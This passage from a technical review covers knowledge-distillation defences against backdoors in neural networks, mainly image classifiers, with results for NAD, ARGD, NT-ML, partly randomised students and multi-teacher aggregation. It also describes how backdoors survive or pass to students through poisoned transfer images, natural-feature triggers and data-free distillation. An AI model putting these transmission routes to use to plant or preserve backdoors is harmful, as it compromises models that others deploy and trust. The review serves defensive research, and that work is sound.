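These results date from 2020 and 2021, and the networks had clean accuracies of only 81% to 86% even before the repair, while the ResNets in later studies usually start above 90%. Li and colleagues also set β separately for each attack, which isn't possible for a defender who doesn't know the attack.

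One test in the NAD paper suggests how much the method's results can vary by chance. It compared attention maps that sum the channels with maps that average them. The average is the sum divided by the number of channels, and normalisation cancels that constant, so the two versions should define the same loss. Yet when the maps used absolute values instead of squares, the final ASR for BadNets was 6.9% with the sum and 12.3% with the average. Unless the code differed from the formula, this gap of about 5 points is due to chance. Smaller gaps between repair methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless they recur across many attacks.

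### Why a flawed teacher can help

The 2024 survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* points out that a defender has no clean teacher, and that fine-tuning may fail to produce one. In the original results, for example, fine-tuning left an ASR of 75% against the clean-label attack, but a student taught by a similarly fine-tuned teacher ended at 9%.

The student is fine-tuned to match the teacher's attention maps only on clean images. Whatever remains of the teacher's backdoor is mostly inactive on those images, so the maps contain little of it for the student to copy. This explains why fine-tuning doesn't have to transfer the teacher's backdoor to the student, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning removes the backdoor the student already had.

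According to Li and colleagues, fine-tuning weakens the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthens its response to ordinary features. The student gains this improvement through the attention maps and adds to it with its own training, so the erasing effect accumulates.

One experiment on neural attention distillation (NAD) varied which model taught which. The attack success rate fell sharply when the fine-tuned model taught the original backdoored one, as usual, but only slightly when the roles were reversed. Both pairings start with the same distance between the two models' attention maps, so the direction in which the student moves must matter. The success rate was also low when both models were fine-tuned copies, but that student had already lost much of its backdoor before NAD began.

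A third kind of teacher is harder to fit into this explanation. Li and colleagues trained a new network on only the 5% clean set and used it to teach the backdoored model. This reduced the mean ASR by more than 80% and worked better than the usual teacher against the Trojan attack. This teacher never had a backdoor, so it has no erasing effect to pass on, but it does provide attention maps from a model that learned without the trigger.

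The teacher also doesn't need to be a good classifier. Against BadNets, five new teachers with 10 to 40 layers, some of them twice as wide as the student, had clean accuracies of only 61% to 65%, yet their students ended with ASRs of 3.0% to 4.7%. The students' clean accuracy fell to between 75% and 79%, compared with 81% under a fine-tuned teacher. Even with 20% of the training data, a new teacher reduced accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered the ASR by only 0.15 points more than a fine-tuned one.

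Another possible explanation is that the attention term disrupts the student, and training on clean images then rebuilds it without the backdoor. Results from early in training fit this explanation. Against BadNets, clean accuracy dropped from 86% to 47% after the first pass through the clean set, then recovered to 82% by the fifth. The ASR was 1.4% after the first pass, rose to 9.8% after the second and ended at 4.2%. Maps without squaring caused a smaller drop in accuracy, to 69%, and left a higher ASR of 6.9%. TSC's first path damages a model in a similar way before the second path repairs it. But disruption can't fully explain the result, because the backdoored teacher was much less effective than the fine-tuned one.

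Two further experiments suggest that applying NAD for longer does not keep removing more of the backdoor. Five rounds against BadNets did no better than one and sometimes raised the ASR by 2 points, although there was little left to remove, so this was not a demanding test. Longer training caused a clearer problem. When Li and colleagues ran NAD for 20 passes against BadNets and the clean-label attack, the student began to overfit to its partly repaired teacher and take on its flaws, so it was cleaner than the teacher for only part of the training run.

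Li and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves, at around the fifth pass. This is practical, but clean accuracy doesn't measure the backdoor, so a defender can't confirm that she stopped in time.

The evidence best fits the view that the teacher works by briefly steering the student away from its original features. The teacher's attention maps need to differ from the student's and depend less on the trigger, but the teacher doesn't need to be clean or accurate. Cleaning it more carefully may not help. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) compared four ways of preparing a teacher for image encoders altered by BadEncoder. Plain fine-tuning produced a better teacher than any of the other three methods, two of which pruned neurons while the third reconstructed the trigger and trained against it.

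Using attention maps instead of raw activations made a large difference in the original test. When Li and colleagues matched the activations channel by channel, the BadNets backdoor still worked on 98% of triggered images, far more than after fine-tuning alone. They argue that a trigger's effect is spread over many channels and that an attention map combines it. Raw matching may also hold each channel close to its value in the teacher, which started from the same backdoored weights. It would then not change a backdoor channel whose activation is equally low in both models on clean images.

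### Comparing relations between layers

NAD compares the student's first map with the teacher's first map, the second with the second, and so on. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also compare how the maps within each model relate to one another. Their method, ARGD, treats each map as a node in a graph and joins every pair of nodes with an edge. The weight of an edge is the distance between the two maps after scaling them to the same size:

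E^{ij} = ‖A^i − A^j‖₂.

The student's loss has three terms in addition to the classification loss. The node term is NAD's distance between maps of the same layer. The edge term is the squared difference between the teacher's and student's edge weights, averaged over all pairs of layers:

L_edge = (2 / (k(k − 1))) · Σ_{i<j} (E_T^{ij} − E_S^{ij})²,

where k is the number of maps. The third term compares every student map with every teacher map and gives more weight to pairs that a small learned function judges to be related. A student could match each of the teacher's maps roughly and still change too much or too little from one layer to the next, and the edge term penalises that.

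For one triggered image, Xia and colleagues report that the teacher's edge weights were 0.890 between the first and second groups of layers and 0.873 between the second and third. After NAD, the student's were 0.984 and 0.734. After ARGD, they were 0.913 and 0.794, both closer to the teacher's.

They tested the method with WRN-16-1 on CIFAR-10 and 5% clean data. Adding the terms one at a time gave these averages over six attacks:

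| Training signal | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 87.53 | 81.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.29 | 79.31 |
| Plus node term (NAD) | 5.70 | 79.04 |
| Plus edge term | 3.03 | 79.88 |
| Plus third term (ARGD) | 2.41 | 80.38 |

Most of ARGD's gain over NAD comes from the edge term. Xia and colleagues report that ARGD reduces ASR by up to 94.85% compared with NAD, but this is a relative reduction on Blended, where ASR was 2.33% with NAD and 0.12% with ARGD. About half of the average gain comes from SIG, where ASR was 11.8% with NAD and 1.8% with ARGD.

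Fine-tuning worked so well in this test that it left little room for either method to do better. The fine-tuning baseline trained the teacher for ten more passes, so it had about as much training as NAD's teacher and student combined. Xia and colleagues also poisoned more of the data, usually 20%, and their clean-label attack worked on only 46% of triggered images before any repair. Because fine-tuning alone removed most of the backdoors, the teachers were probably nearly clean, so the results are weak evidence of how ARGD would perform with a badly backdoored teacher.

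ARGD's advantage was most useful when there was very little clean data. With 1% of the training set, it left an ASR of 3.6% and a clean accuracy of 76.6%. NAD left an ASR of 6.4% and reduced accuracy to 64.1%, while fine-tuning left an ASR of 7.8% and kept accuracy at 76.0%. A defender with so few images would have had good reason to prefer fine-tuning to NAD, but ARGD had a lower ASR and higher accuracy than either.

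### A network that teaches itself

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, remove the separate teacher. They divide the backdoored network into sections by depth and attach a small classifier to each of the shallower ones. During repair, every classifier learns the correct labels of the clean images, while the shallow sections also learn to match the attention map of the deepest one. With A_i for the map of section i and A_D for that of the deepest, the loss is

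L = Σ_i [ CE(q_i, y) + β · ‖ A_i/‖A_i‖₂ − A_D/‖A_D‖₂ ‖₂ ],

where q_i is the prediction of classifier i. The defender removes the extra classifiers afterwards, so the repaired model has its original structure.

A second stage uses the suspect training data without its labels. For each image, the model predicts the class of a slightly altered copy. If the prediction is confident enough, the model trains on a heavily distorted copy of the same image, with that prediction as the label. This gives the defender many more images than the clean set contains.

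The tests used PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data. Among the newer attacks, WaNet warps the image slightly, the frequency attack adds a smooth low-frequency pattern, and ATTEQ-NN positions the trigger to suit the dataset's features, so the trigger can overlap the main object. The values are attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent.

| Attack | Fine-tuning | NAD | First stage only | Both stages |
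| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Blended | 94.1 | 48.1 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Frequency | 93.6 | 75.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| ATTEQ-NN | 99.5 | 99.3 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| WaNet | 14.7 | 23.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 60.6 | 49.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The gains over NAD are far too large to be chance, and the method also worked when NAD failed. With a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, the ATTEQ-NN attack still had an ASR of 100% after NAD, but only 1.0% after the method's first stage. Clean accuracy in this test fell from 71% to 61%.

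It is less clear which part of the first stage removes the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues attribute the repair to sections that carry the backdoor to different degrees and clean one another, and cite NAD's success as support. But the added classifiers alone would force the shallow layers to learn features that identify the object, and would do so more directly than fine-tuning at the output alone. The researchers removed each whole stage but not the attention term alone, so their tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

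The second stage raised mean clean accuracy from 90.0% to 95.2%, above the 90.8% that the models had before any repair. It requires a large supply of images, which a defender with only a finished model and a small clean set lacks. It also has to follow the first stage. When Zhang and colleagues applied it directly to backdoored models, the ASR stayed above 99% for Blended and ATTEQ-NN, because a backdoored model confidently gives triggered images the attacker's label and so restores the false labels that this stage discards. After the first stage, the share of poisoned images mattered much less. Raising it from zero to 75% changed the ASR by less than half a point for three attacks, though for ATTEQ-NN the ASR rose from 6.1% to 9.3%.

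### Two students of the poisoned data

In *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025), the defender has more control because she has the poisoned dataset and trains the model herself. She can therefore prepare both the teacher and the student from the beginning.

She first trains a network normally, and it acquires the backdoor. When this network sees a picture of a dog with a trigger, it answers "truck", the attacker's target, but the probabilities of the other classes still contain useful information. Huo and Wolter found that the true class was among the top two more than 80% of the time for BadNets. The defender therefore trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, after removing the class given by each image's label and rescaling the rest. In symbols, for a label t and logits z,

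p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j), for i ≠ t.

For the dog image with the trigger, this removes "truck" and usually leaves "dog" with the highest probability. For an ordinary dog image, it removes the correct class, "dog", but the remaining probabilities still show which classes resemble dogs.

This non-target training weakens the backdoor but doesn't remove it. On CIFAR-10 the mean ASR fell from 94% to 78%, and only the clean-label attack's ASR fell greatly, from 100% to 46%. Mean clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Each pass took about twice as long as in ordinary training, but the second network needed a third as many passes, so it added roughly 70% to the training time.

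In the second stage, mutual learning, the two networks train each other on the clean set. The second network learns to match the first one's softened outputs, which helps it regain accuracy. The first learns to match the second's internal activations, which helps weaken its backdoor. The defender keeps the second network. When Huo and Wolter fixed the more accurate, backdoored network as the teacher, the student was accurate but had a high ASR. When they reversed the roles, accuracy and ASR were both low. Updating both networks at once gave the best combination of the two, perhaps because the teacher loses its backdoor while it is still training the student.

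Huo and Wolter also measured accuracy on triggered inputs, which most repair studies leave out. These are the CIFAR-10 averages, in per cent, for ResNet-18, six attacks and 5% clean data:

| Repair | ASR | Accuracy on triggered inputs | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.4 | 14.4 | 91.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 13.2 | 62.7 | 84.4 |
| NAD | 12.0 | 65.6 | 86.9 |
| FT-SAM | 16.1 | 65.2 | 88.7 |
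| NT-ML | 3.3 | 74.3 | 88.0 |

NAD had a slightly lower ASR than fine-tuning and classified slightly more triggered images correctly. After either repair, the model still put more than a fifth of triggered images in a class that was neither the correct one nor the attacker's. NT-ML was best on both measures, though it still misclassified a quarter of triggered images. For Refool, it classified only 44% of them correctly, perhaps because the reflection obscures the picture even for a model without a backdoor.

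On traffic signs, the mean ASR was 3.8% for NT-ML and 25% for NAD. On CIFAR-100, NAD had a slightly lower ASR than NT-ML (3.3% against 3.9%), but its clean accuracy was 61%, compared with 66% for NT-ML. NT-ML has one advantage in these comparisons, because it starts with a second network that has already lost part of its backdoor, while the other methods repair a single finished model.

NT-ML's results also make the case for attention maps less clear. Replacing raw activations with squared-sum maps only changed the mean ASR from 3.3% to 3.5%, whereas in NAD the same choice determined whether the defense worked. Huo and Wolter suggest that their two networks differ mainly in their backdoor neurons, and that a map blurs this difference by adding up the channels. NT-ML also differs from NAD in that the network learning from the activations has a teacher with a separate training history, so matching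 channels doesn't tie it to its own backdoored weights.

### Other kinds of model

Attention maps from convolutional channels have no direct counterpart in a language model, which limits where NAD can be applied. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) applied NAD to a model that answers questions about pictures, but only to the part that processes the image. The ASR fell from 92.0% to 89.3%, and the score on ordinary questions dropped by 3.3 points. The backdoor may have depended partly on the language component, which NAD left unchanged.

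Other recent methods keep the teacher and student but change what they compare. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) tested distillation on a model that sorts unlabelled images into groups. The teacher was trained without poisoned images. The student started from the attacked model and trained on clean images amounting to about 10% of the dataset. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 73.3% to 85.8%, so the student still put some of them in the wrong group, even with a clean teacher.

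A defender who can produce triggered inputs has a simpler option, because the backdoored model already gives good answers when the trigger is absent. She can freeze that model as the teacher, give it the clean version of an input, and train a copy to give the same answer to the triggered version. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) does this for text-to-image models, guiding the correction with the layers that connect words to regions of the picture. It reports removing all backdoors that insert a pixel pattern and 93% of those that change the style.

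*TMT* (2026) applies the idea to models that control robots. It runs the same actions in two environments, one with the trigger and one without. The frozen teacher chooses these actions from the trigger-free view, and the student learns to reproduce them from both views. Unlike NAD, this trains the student directly on inputs that activate the backdoor, so the teacher's own backdoor does no harm as long as the teacher's view stays free of the trigger.

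## Training a new student from a suspect teacher

NAD starts from weights that already contain the backdoor and tries to remove it. A defender can instead train a new student network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the suspect model's outputs on clean inputs, and then discard the suspect model.

In *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, Yoshida and Fujino (2020) proposed that a defender with a backdoored image classifier use it as the teacher and train a new student on clean, unlabeled images. They expect the student to stay clean because these images don't activate the teacher's backdoor, and they report that it performed as well as a model that had never had a backdoor.

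### Why a fresh student should stay clean

The student trains on only the teacher term of the standard distillation loss, which measures how far the student's softened outputs are from the teacher's. The defender computes this term over a transfer set, the images she feeds to both networks.

A model with two inputs shows what this does to a backdoor. Let x₁ be the ordinary content of a picture and x₂ a corner pixel that is zero unless the trigger is present. The teacher computes x₁ + 10x₂, and the student computes a·x₁ + b·x₂. If the student learns by squared error, then once a has reached the teacher's value of 1, the gradient for b is

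2x₂²(b − 10).

On clean pictures x₂ = 0, so the gradient for b is zero and b never changes. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher therefore keeps b = 10 and the whole backdoor, while one that starts with b near zero stays there and hardly responds to the trigger. The same zero gradient is why a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

This argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the transfer set contains no triggered images. If it does, x₂ = 1 on those images and b moves towards 10. The attacker wouldn't have to mislabel them, because the teacher produces the false label.

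The second is that clean images contain nothing that resembles the trigger. If the corner pixel is usually 0.1 instead of zero, the gradient for b is a hundredth as large as with the full trigger, but it still moves b towards 10. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* raises a similar concern about synthetic images, which a defender might use when she has no real ones.

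The third assumption is that the teacher's answers on clean images carry no usable trace of the backdoor. *BackWeak* (2025) describes an attack that violates this assumption by fine-tuning a teacher so that its backdoor slightly affects its answers on clean images.

Even if all three hold, the student may not be accurate. It has to learn every useful feature from the transfer set, while a repaired model keeps most of what it learned from the full training data.

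### Finding the poisoned examples

A defender who also has the poisoned training data can use the student to find the poisoned images in it. In *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, Yoshida and Fujino compare the two models' predictions on the training images. For an image of a frog with a trigger and the false label "truck", the teacher predicts "truck" and a clean student should predict "frog", so the disagreement marks the image as suspicious. They also combine removal and detection in *Disabling Backdoor and Identifying Poison Data by using Knowledge Distillation*. After dropping the suspicious images, a defender could train the student further on the rest, which should recover some of the accuracy lost by using a small transfer set.

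The comparison will also flag clean images that the student gets wrong. Suppose that 2,500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and that the models disagree on 95% of the poisoned images and 8% of the clean ones. The defender would discard 2,375 poisoned images along with 3,800 clean ones, many of them difficult examples that would help the student most. The remaining data would still contain 125 poisoned images, or about 0.3%. That could be enough to plant the backdoor again, since Chen and colleagues needed only 115 images in a much larger dataset.

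Clean-label attacks such as SIG are harder to detect this way. The backdoored teacher and a clean student can both correctly assign a poisoned image to the target class, so they agree and the image stays in the training set.

### Randomising only part of the network

In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) compromise between a fresh student and a copied one by copying the suspect model and replacing about 20% of its weights with random values. They then train this student only to match the teacher's softened outputs, without labels. Some randomness is essential because an exact copy would already match the teacher on every input, so the loss would be zero.

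They randomise 1% of the weights in the earliest layers of a ResNet-18 and 27% in the last two blocks. Early layers detect simple features that are hard to relearn from a few images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.6% with this arrangement, 91.4% when they spread the randomness evenly, and 86.3% when they put most of it in the early layers.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, averaged over BadNets, Blended, the input-aware attack, the clean-label attack, SIG and WaNet. For each attack, the researchers trained 14 backdoored models with different target classes or random seeds. Every repair used 2,500 images, and all but the last also used the images' labels.

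| Repair | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.7% / 97.2% | 97.9% / 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% / 21.3% | 99.8% / 54.9% |
| MCR | 87.7% / 3.0% | 99.7% / 27.2% |
| NAD | 91.8% / 11.3% | 99.8% / 31.8% |
| Partly randomised student | 91.6% / 3.7% | 97.1% / 0.5% |

The student did especially well on traffic signs. The SIG backdoor still worked on more than 90% of triggered images after fine-tuning, MCR or NAD, but on only 1.6% with the student. The student's clean accuracy on traffic signs was lower because the other methods could use the true labels to correct the original model's mistakes. In a smaller test on ten classes of larger ImageNet photographs, the student's mean ASR was 2.4%, slightly worse than the 1.7% for fine-tuning.

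One comparison helps separate the effect of randomising the weights from that of the teacher. Pang and colleagues trained the same student on the teacher's top answer for each image instead of its full probabilities. Those answers are nearly always correct for clean CIFAR-10 images, so this closely resembles ordinary fine-tuning from partly random weights. The mean ASR was 2.8%, compared with 21.3% after fine-tuning the original weights. Randomisation therefore seems to account for most of the backdoor's removal, while the full probabilities add about 1 point of clean accuracy.

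The teacher's answers can still cause problems. When Pang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate for BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 10% to 20%, the student's ASR rose from 3.0% to 19.3%. They suspect that the teacher had become biased towards the target class even on clean images and that the student inherited this bias, which would violate the third assumption.

They also tested transfer images from different datasets. For CIFAR-10 models, using 2,500 photographs from Tiny-ImageNet kept clean accuracy at 91.1%, but the Blended backdoor still worked on 61.8% of triggered images. With 2,500 traffic signs, clean accuracy fell to 82.6% and the WaNet backdoor still worked on 83.9% of triggered images. Using 20,000 photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes did better on average, with a clean accuracy of 92.0% and an attack success rate of 9.7%.

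The ASR tended to rise for Blended, SIG and WaNet as the researchers took more images from either photograph collection. They attribute this to faint noise in some web photographs that resembles these triggers, which would violate the second assumption. However, their student kept about 80% of the backdoored weights, so the transfer images may have taught it the backdoor again or may only have failed to remove what was already there. Distinguishing the two would require a student with entirely random weights.

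### Students for poisoned image encoders

*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* includes new students trained from suspect teachers. It uses SimCLR to train ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 and attacks them with either BadEncoder, which alters the encoder's training, or BASSL, which only adds triggers to some of the unlabelled training images.

The defender had 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images. She first repaired the poisoned encoder to make a teacher, then trained a student to match the teacher's attention maps. The student could start from the poisoned encoder (as in NAD), from random weights, or from random weights after a short warm-up on the clean images with SimCLR's training method. To test each encoder, the researchers trained classifiers on its features to recognize everyday photographs (STL10), traffic signs and house numbers (SVHN).

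These are the averages over the three tasks when the defender made the teacher by fine-tuning, with accuracy followed by ASR.

| Encoder | BadEncoder | BASSL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 75.9% / 99.2% | 72.8% / 62.0% |
| Fine-tuned teacher, no student | 68.0% / 21.6% | 69.8% / 13.9% |
| Student from the poisoned encoder | 69.5% / 27.5% | 70.7% / 9.3% |
| Student from random weights | 70.2% / 17.5% | 69.5% / 5.9% |
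| Student after a warm-up | 68.8% / 15.3% | 70.2% / 8.9% |

The abstract reports that distillation reduced the attack success rate from 80.87% to 27.51%. The first number averages both attacks, but the second is for BadEncoder alone and for the student that started from the poisoned encoder. For that student, distillation reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 99% to 27.5%.

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the teacher. A randomly initialised student then lowered the attack success rate by another 4 points for BadEncoder and 8 for BASSL. Every teacher had already been repaired, so these experiments don't test whether a randomly initialised student would learn the backdoor from an unrepaired teacher.

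Against BadEncoder, starting the student from random weights instead of the poisoned encoder reduced the ASR by 10 points without lowering accuracy. The researchers recommend a warm-up because they found that students with random starting weights lost too much accuracy, but the table doesn't show this. The problem arose mainly with teachers that the defender had repaired in other ways, and on traffic signs. For example, when the defender repaired a BadEncoder model by reconstructing its trigger, the random student's accuracy on traffic signs fell to 19%, compared with 56% after a warm-up.

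With a warm-up student, matching raw activations gave an ASR of 15.9% for BadEncoder, almost the same as the 15.3% for matching attention maps. In NAD, by contrast, matching raw activations left a BadNets backdoor almost intact. It may have failed there because it tied the student to its own backdoored weights, which a fresh student doesn't have. Another kind of attention loss, which concentrates on a small share of the neurons, reduced mean accuracy to 55.5% for BadEncoder and 42.9% for BASSL.

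The remaining ASRs are hard to interpret. The researchers count triggered images that already belong to the target class, so even a perfect classifier would have an ASR of about 10% on STL10. The random student's ASR of 11.9% for BadEncoder may therefore reflect almost no backdoor. On SVHN, its ASR was 35.0%, close to the teacher's 37.1%. The student may have picked up part of the teacher's backdoor, but ordinary errors could also explain this result, because the researchers don't report results for an encoder that was never attacked.

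They also tried three newer attacks on encoders. Distillation reduced the attack success rate from 44% to 10% for CTRL and from 77% to 11% for DRUPE, but only from 52% to 41% for BLTO. BLTO optimises the trigger together with the encoder's features, and they think this mixes the backdoor with ordinary features, making them hard to separate by distillation.

### Combining several suspect teachers

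A defender who can get several suspect models might hope to use them to correct one another. Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025) tested this in *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, using seven ResNet-34 models whose backdoors had the same target class but different triggers. For CIFAR-10, they made three of the triggers about 75% similar to simulate suppliers with related attacks.

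The defender averages the seven models' logits and trains an intermediate network on a clean set, using both these averages and the true labels as targets. She then trains a smaller ResNet-18 student on the intermediate network's outputs for the same images. The clean set was 10% of the training data, or 4,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10.

The researchers compared this with two kinds of voting that need no further training. Soft voting averages the models' answers, while hard voting counts each model's top answer. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

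| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never backdoored | 85.3 | 2.9 | 76.7 |
| Soft voting | 83.9 | 12.0 | 69.6 |
| Hard voting | 83.1 | 5.1 | 76.9 |
| Intermediate network | 68.6 | 2.6 | 60.3 |
| Final student | 66.8 | 5.4 | 58.2 |

The 2.6% ASR that Heydari and colleagues highlight belongs to the intermediate network. The final student had about the same ASR as hard voting but was 16 points less accurate on clean images. It was also less accurate than any of the seven teachers, which scored between 73% and 79%. Its main advantage is that it is smaller, with 2.8 million parameters to each teacher's 8.2 million.

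On MNIST, both distilled networks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.1% and a clean accuracy of 98.9%. Hard voting had an ASR of 5.6% and an accuracy of 99.5%, so the distilled networks were clearly safer on this dataset and only 0.6 percentage points less accurate.

These tests don't show that using several teachers helped. Heydari and colleagues did not distil from a single teacher or train a network on the clean set alone, and either might have produced an equally low ASR. Averaging the teachers' predictions can dilute the effect of a trigger that only one of them responds to, but only on triggered inputs, which the student never sees during training. Several teachers could still help by giving better predictions on clean images, since soft voting was more accurate than any single teacher, and by diluting traces of a backdoor in those predictions. Measuring either benefit would require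 a comparison with distillation from a single teacher.

### Data and computing power

Distillation takes much less compute than repeating the original training if the transfer set is small. For most of their attacks, Pang and colleagues trained the original CIFAR-10 models for 200 passes through 50,000 images, or 10 million image presentations. To repair a model, they made 100 passes through 2,500 images, or 250,000 presentations, about 2.5% as many. Each distillation step also runs the images through the teacher, which adds a smaller amount of compute. With 20,000 transfer images, 100 passes would take 2 million presentations, a fifth of the original total.

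Heydari and colleagues trained every network for 15 passes over its training data. The two distillation stages together used 120,000 CIFAR-10 image presentations, compared with 600,000 for the clean model. But the seven suppliers used 1.68 million to train the teachers, so the approach saves computing power only if the teachers already exist.

The saving in data is less certain. Heydari and colleagues' student reached 67% accuracy using 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the teachers' answers. Zhao and colleagues got 50% from 2,500 labelled images alone, but they used fewer images and a different network, so the gap doesn't measure how much the teachers contributed. Pang and colleagues reached 92% with 2,500 images, but this depended on keeping most of the old weights. The encoder students trained from random weights on 2,500 images lost only about 3 to 6 points, but the classifiers built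 on them could still learn from the full labelled training set for each task.

Training a new student is most useful when the defender has many clean images but few labels. If she has enough labelled data, she can train a model without the suspect teacher and avoid the risk that the teacher's outputs contain traces of the backdoor.

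## How a backdoor can pass from teacher to student

Clean transfer images don't activate the teacher's backdoor, so a new student should not learn it from them. This protection can fail in three ways. The transfer images may contain the trigger or something like it. The teacher's internal features or softened outputs may carry traces of the backdoor even on clean images. An attacker may have prepared the teacher so that distillation passes the backdoor on, or so that the student has a working backdoor even though the teacher shows none.

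### Triggers in the transfer images

An attacker who can add images to the transfer set can backdoor the student without changing the teacher. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a clean teacher produced a backdoored student when 10% of the transfer images were poisoned. The poisoned images carried the trigger, and the teacher already assigned them to the attacker's class. Testing the teacher can't reveal this attack, so the defender has to know where her transfer images came from, which is difficult if she collected them from the public web.

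A trigger can also be something that ordinary images contain. *INK* (2023) reports that four standard backdoors mostly failed to survive distillation, even when student and teacher had the same architecture and training data. A backdoor triggered by a natural image feature did survive, with about the same ASR in the student as in the teacher. The teacher gives the attacker's label to clean images that have the feature, so it poisons a clean transfer set. Removing suspicious images helps little, because nothing has been added to the transfer images. A defender with trusted labels might notice that the teacher mislabels images that share a feature.

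### Distillation without real images

If privacy rules or missing data leave a defender with no real images, they can use data-free distillation, which uses synthetic or unrelated images instead. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is safe. They trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different backdoor and a poisoning rate of 10%, and distilled them in four ways. One method used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, two (ZSKT and CMI) generated synthetic images, and the fourth used patches cut from a single large photograph.

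None of the ten backdoors passed to the student through the clean images. Under each of the other three methods, three to eight passed, with attack success rates above 90%.

The way the synthetic images are made explains much of this. The generator P looks for images on which the student has most to learn, which means images on which it disagrees with the teacher:

max_P E_{x ∼ P} [ KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) ],

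where T(x) and S(x) are the outputs of the teacher and student. A triggered image is an excellent candidate, because the teacher gives it the attacker's label and the student doesn't yet.

In the two-input model from the previous section, the teacher computes x₁ + 10x₂, where x₂ is the trigger's corner pixel. Suppose the student has learned to compute only x₁. The squared difference between their outputs is 100x₂², which is zero on every clean picture. A generator that searches for pictures with a large difference will therefore brighten the corner. The student will then acquire the backdoor as it is trained to match the teacher on those pictures.

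This argument shows only that the generator may find the trigger, and in practice its success varied widely. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, for students of the ten teachers. The teachers' own ASRs were 94% to 100%. The third column adds Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), Hong and colleagues' proposed defence. Of the two "invisible" attacks, one limits the overall size of the trigger (L2) and the other limits the number of pixels it changes (L0).

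| Backdoor | ZSKT | ZSKT with ABD | Real clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets, grid | 71.9 / 96.9 | 68.3 / 0.7 | 74.6 / 4.3 |
| BadNets, square | 80.8 / 37.8 | 77.9 / 1.9 | 76.2 / 9.1 |
| Trojan, watermark | 82.7 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 22.5 | 77.5 / 11.1 |
| Trojan, 3 × 3 | 80.9 / 96.8 | 71.7 / 33.3 | 72.9 / 1.7 |
| Trojan, 8 × 8 | 80.5 / 57.2 | 72.6 / 17.8 | 75.2 / 9.3 |
| Blended | 77.0 / 74.4 | 71.5 / 23.1 | 78.0 / 4.3 |
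| Clean-label | 76.8 / 17.5 | 67.4 / 10.2 | 69.4 / 2.1 |
| SIG | 77.9 / 0.0 | 72.2 / 0.0 | 77.4 / 0.0 |
| Invisible, L2 | 82.0 / 0.3 | 70.7 / 1.9 | 77.2 / 1.2 |
| Invisible, L0 | 72.8 / 8.3 | 69.4 / 0.0 | 79.2 / 3.7 |

Hong and colleagues suggest that triggers spread over the whole image are harder to pass on than small patches. SIG fits this explanation, but Blended also covers the whole image and still had an ASR of 74%. The teacher's architecture also matters. When Hong and colleagues replaced the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one, the ASR for the BadNets grid fell from 97% to 5% without any defence.

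Backdoors also passed through the photograph patches, which were made without the teacher. The student's ASR was 100% for the Trojan watermark and 99.6% for the BadNets grid. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's soft outputs can transmit a backdoor even when the images contain no trigger. But they add that the watermark looks like random noise, which image augmentation could produce by chance, so some patches may have resembled the trigger. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to measure how strongly the patches activated the teacher's backdoor.

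This is the most realistic of the three routes because an ordinary backdoor is enough. The attacker doesn't have to expect distillation.

### Filtering the images and unlearning the trigger

The first of ABD's two parts, the Shuffling Vaccine, tries to keep triggered images out of the distillation. The defender copies the teacher and randomly reorders the channels of the copy's last few layers. Unlike the reordering in TSC, this changes what the network computes. The prediction for a clean image usually changes because it depends on many channels. A trigger tends to act through only a few, so the prediction for a triggered image often stays the same. An image is therefore suspicious if the teacher and the shuffled copy give nearly the same output for it. On known examples, scoring images by this similarity ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one about 98% of the time.

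ABD rewards the generator for producing synthetic images on which the normal and shuffled teachers give different outputs. It can't change the photograph patches, so it gives suspicious patches less weight in the student's loss.

Some random shuffles work better than others. To check one without knowing the trigger, the defender scores a batch of surrogate images. If more than 2% of the scores are over three standard deviations below the average, the shuffle probably detects something, and she keeps it. Otherwise she tries again, up to eight times.

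The second part, Self-Retrospection, comes near the end of training. It looks for a single perturbation δ that changes the student's outputs as much as possible across many images, and trains the student to ignore it:

min_θ max_δ (1/n) Σᵢ KL( S(xᵢ | θ) ‖ S(xᵢ + δ | θ) ).

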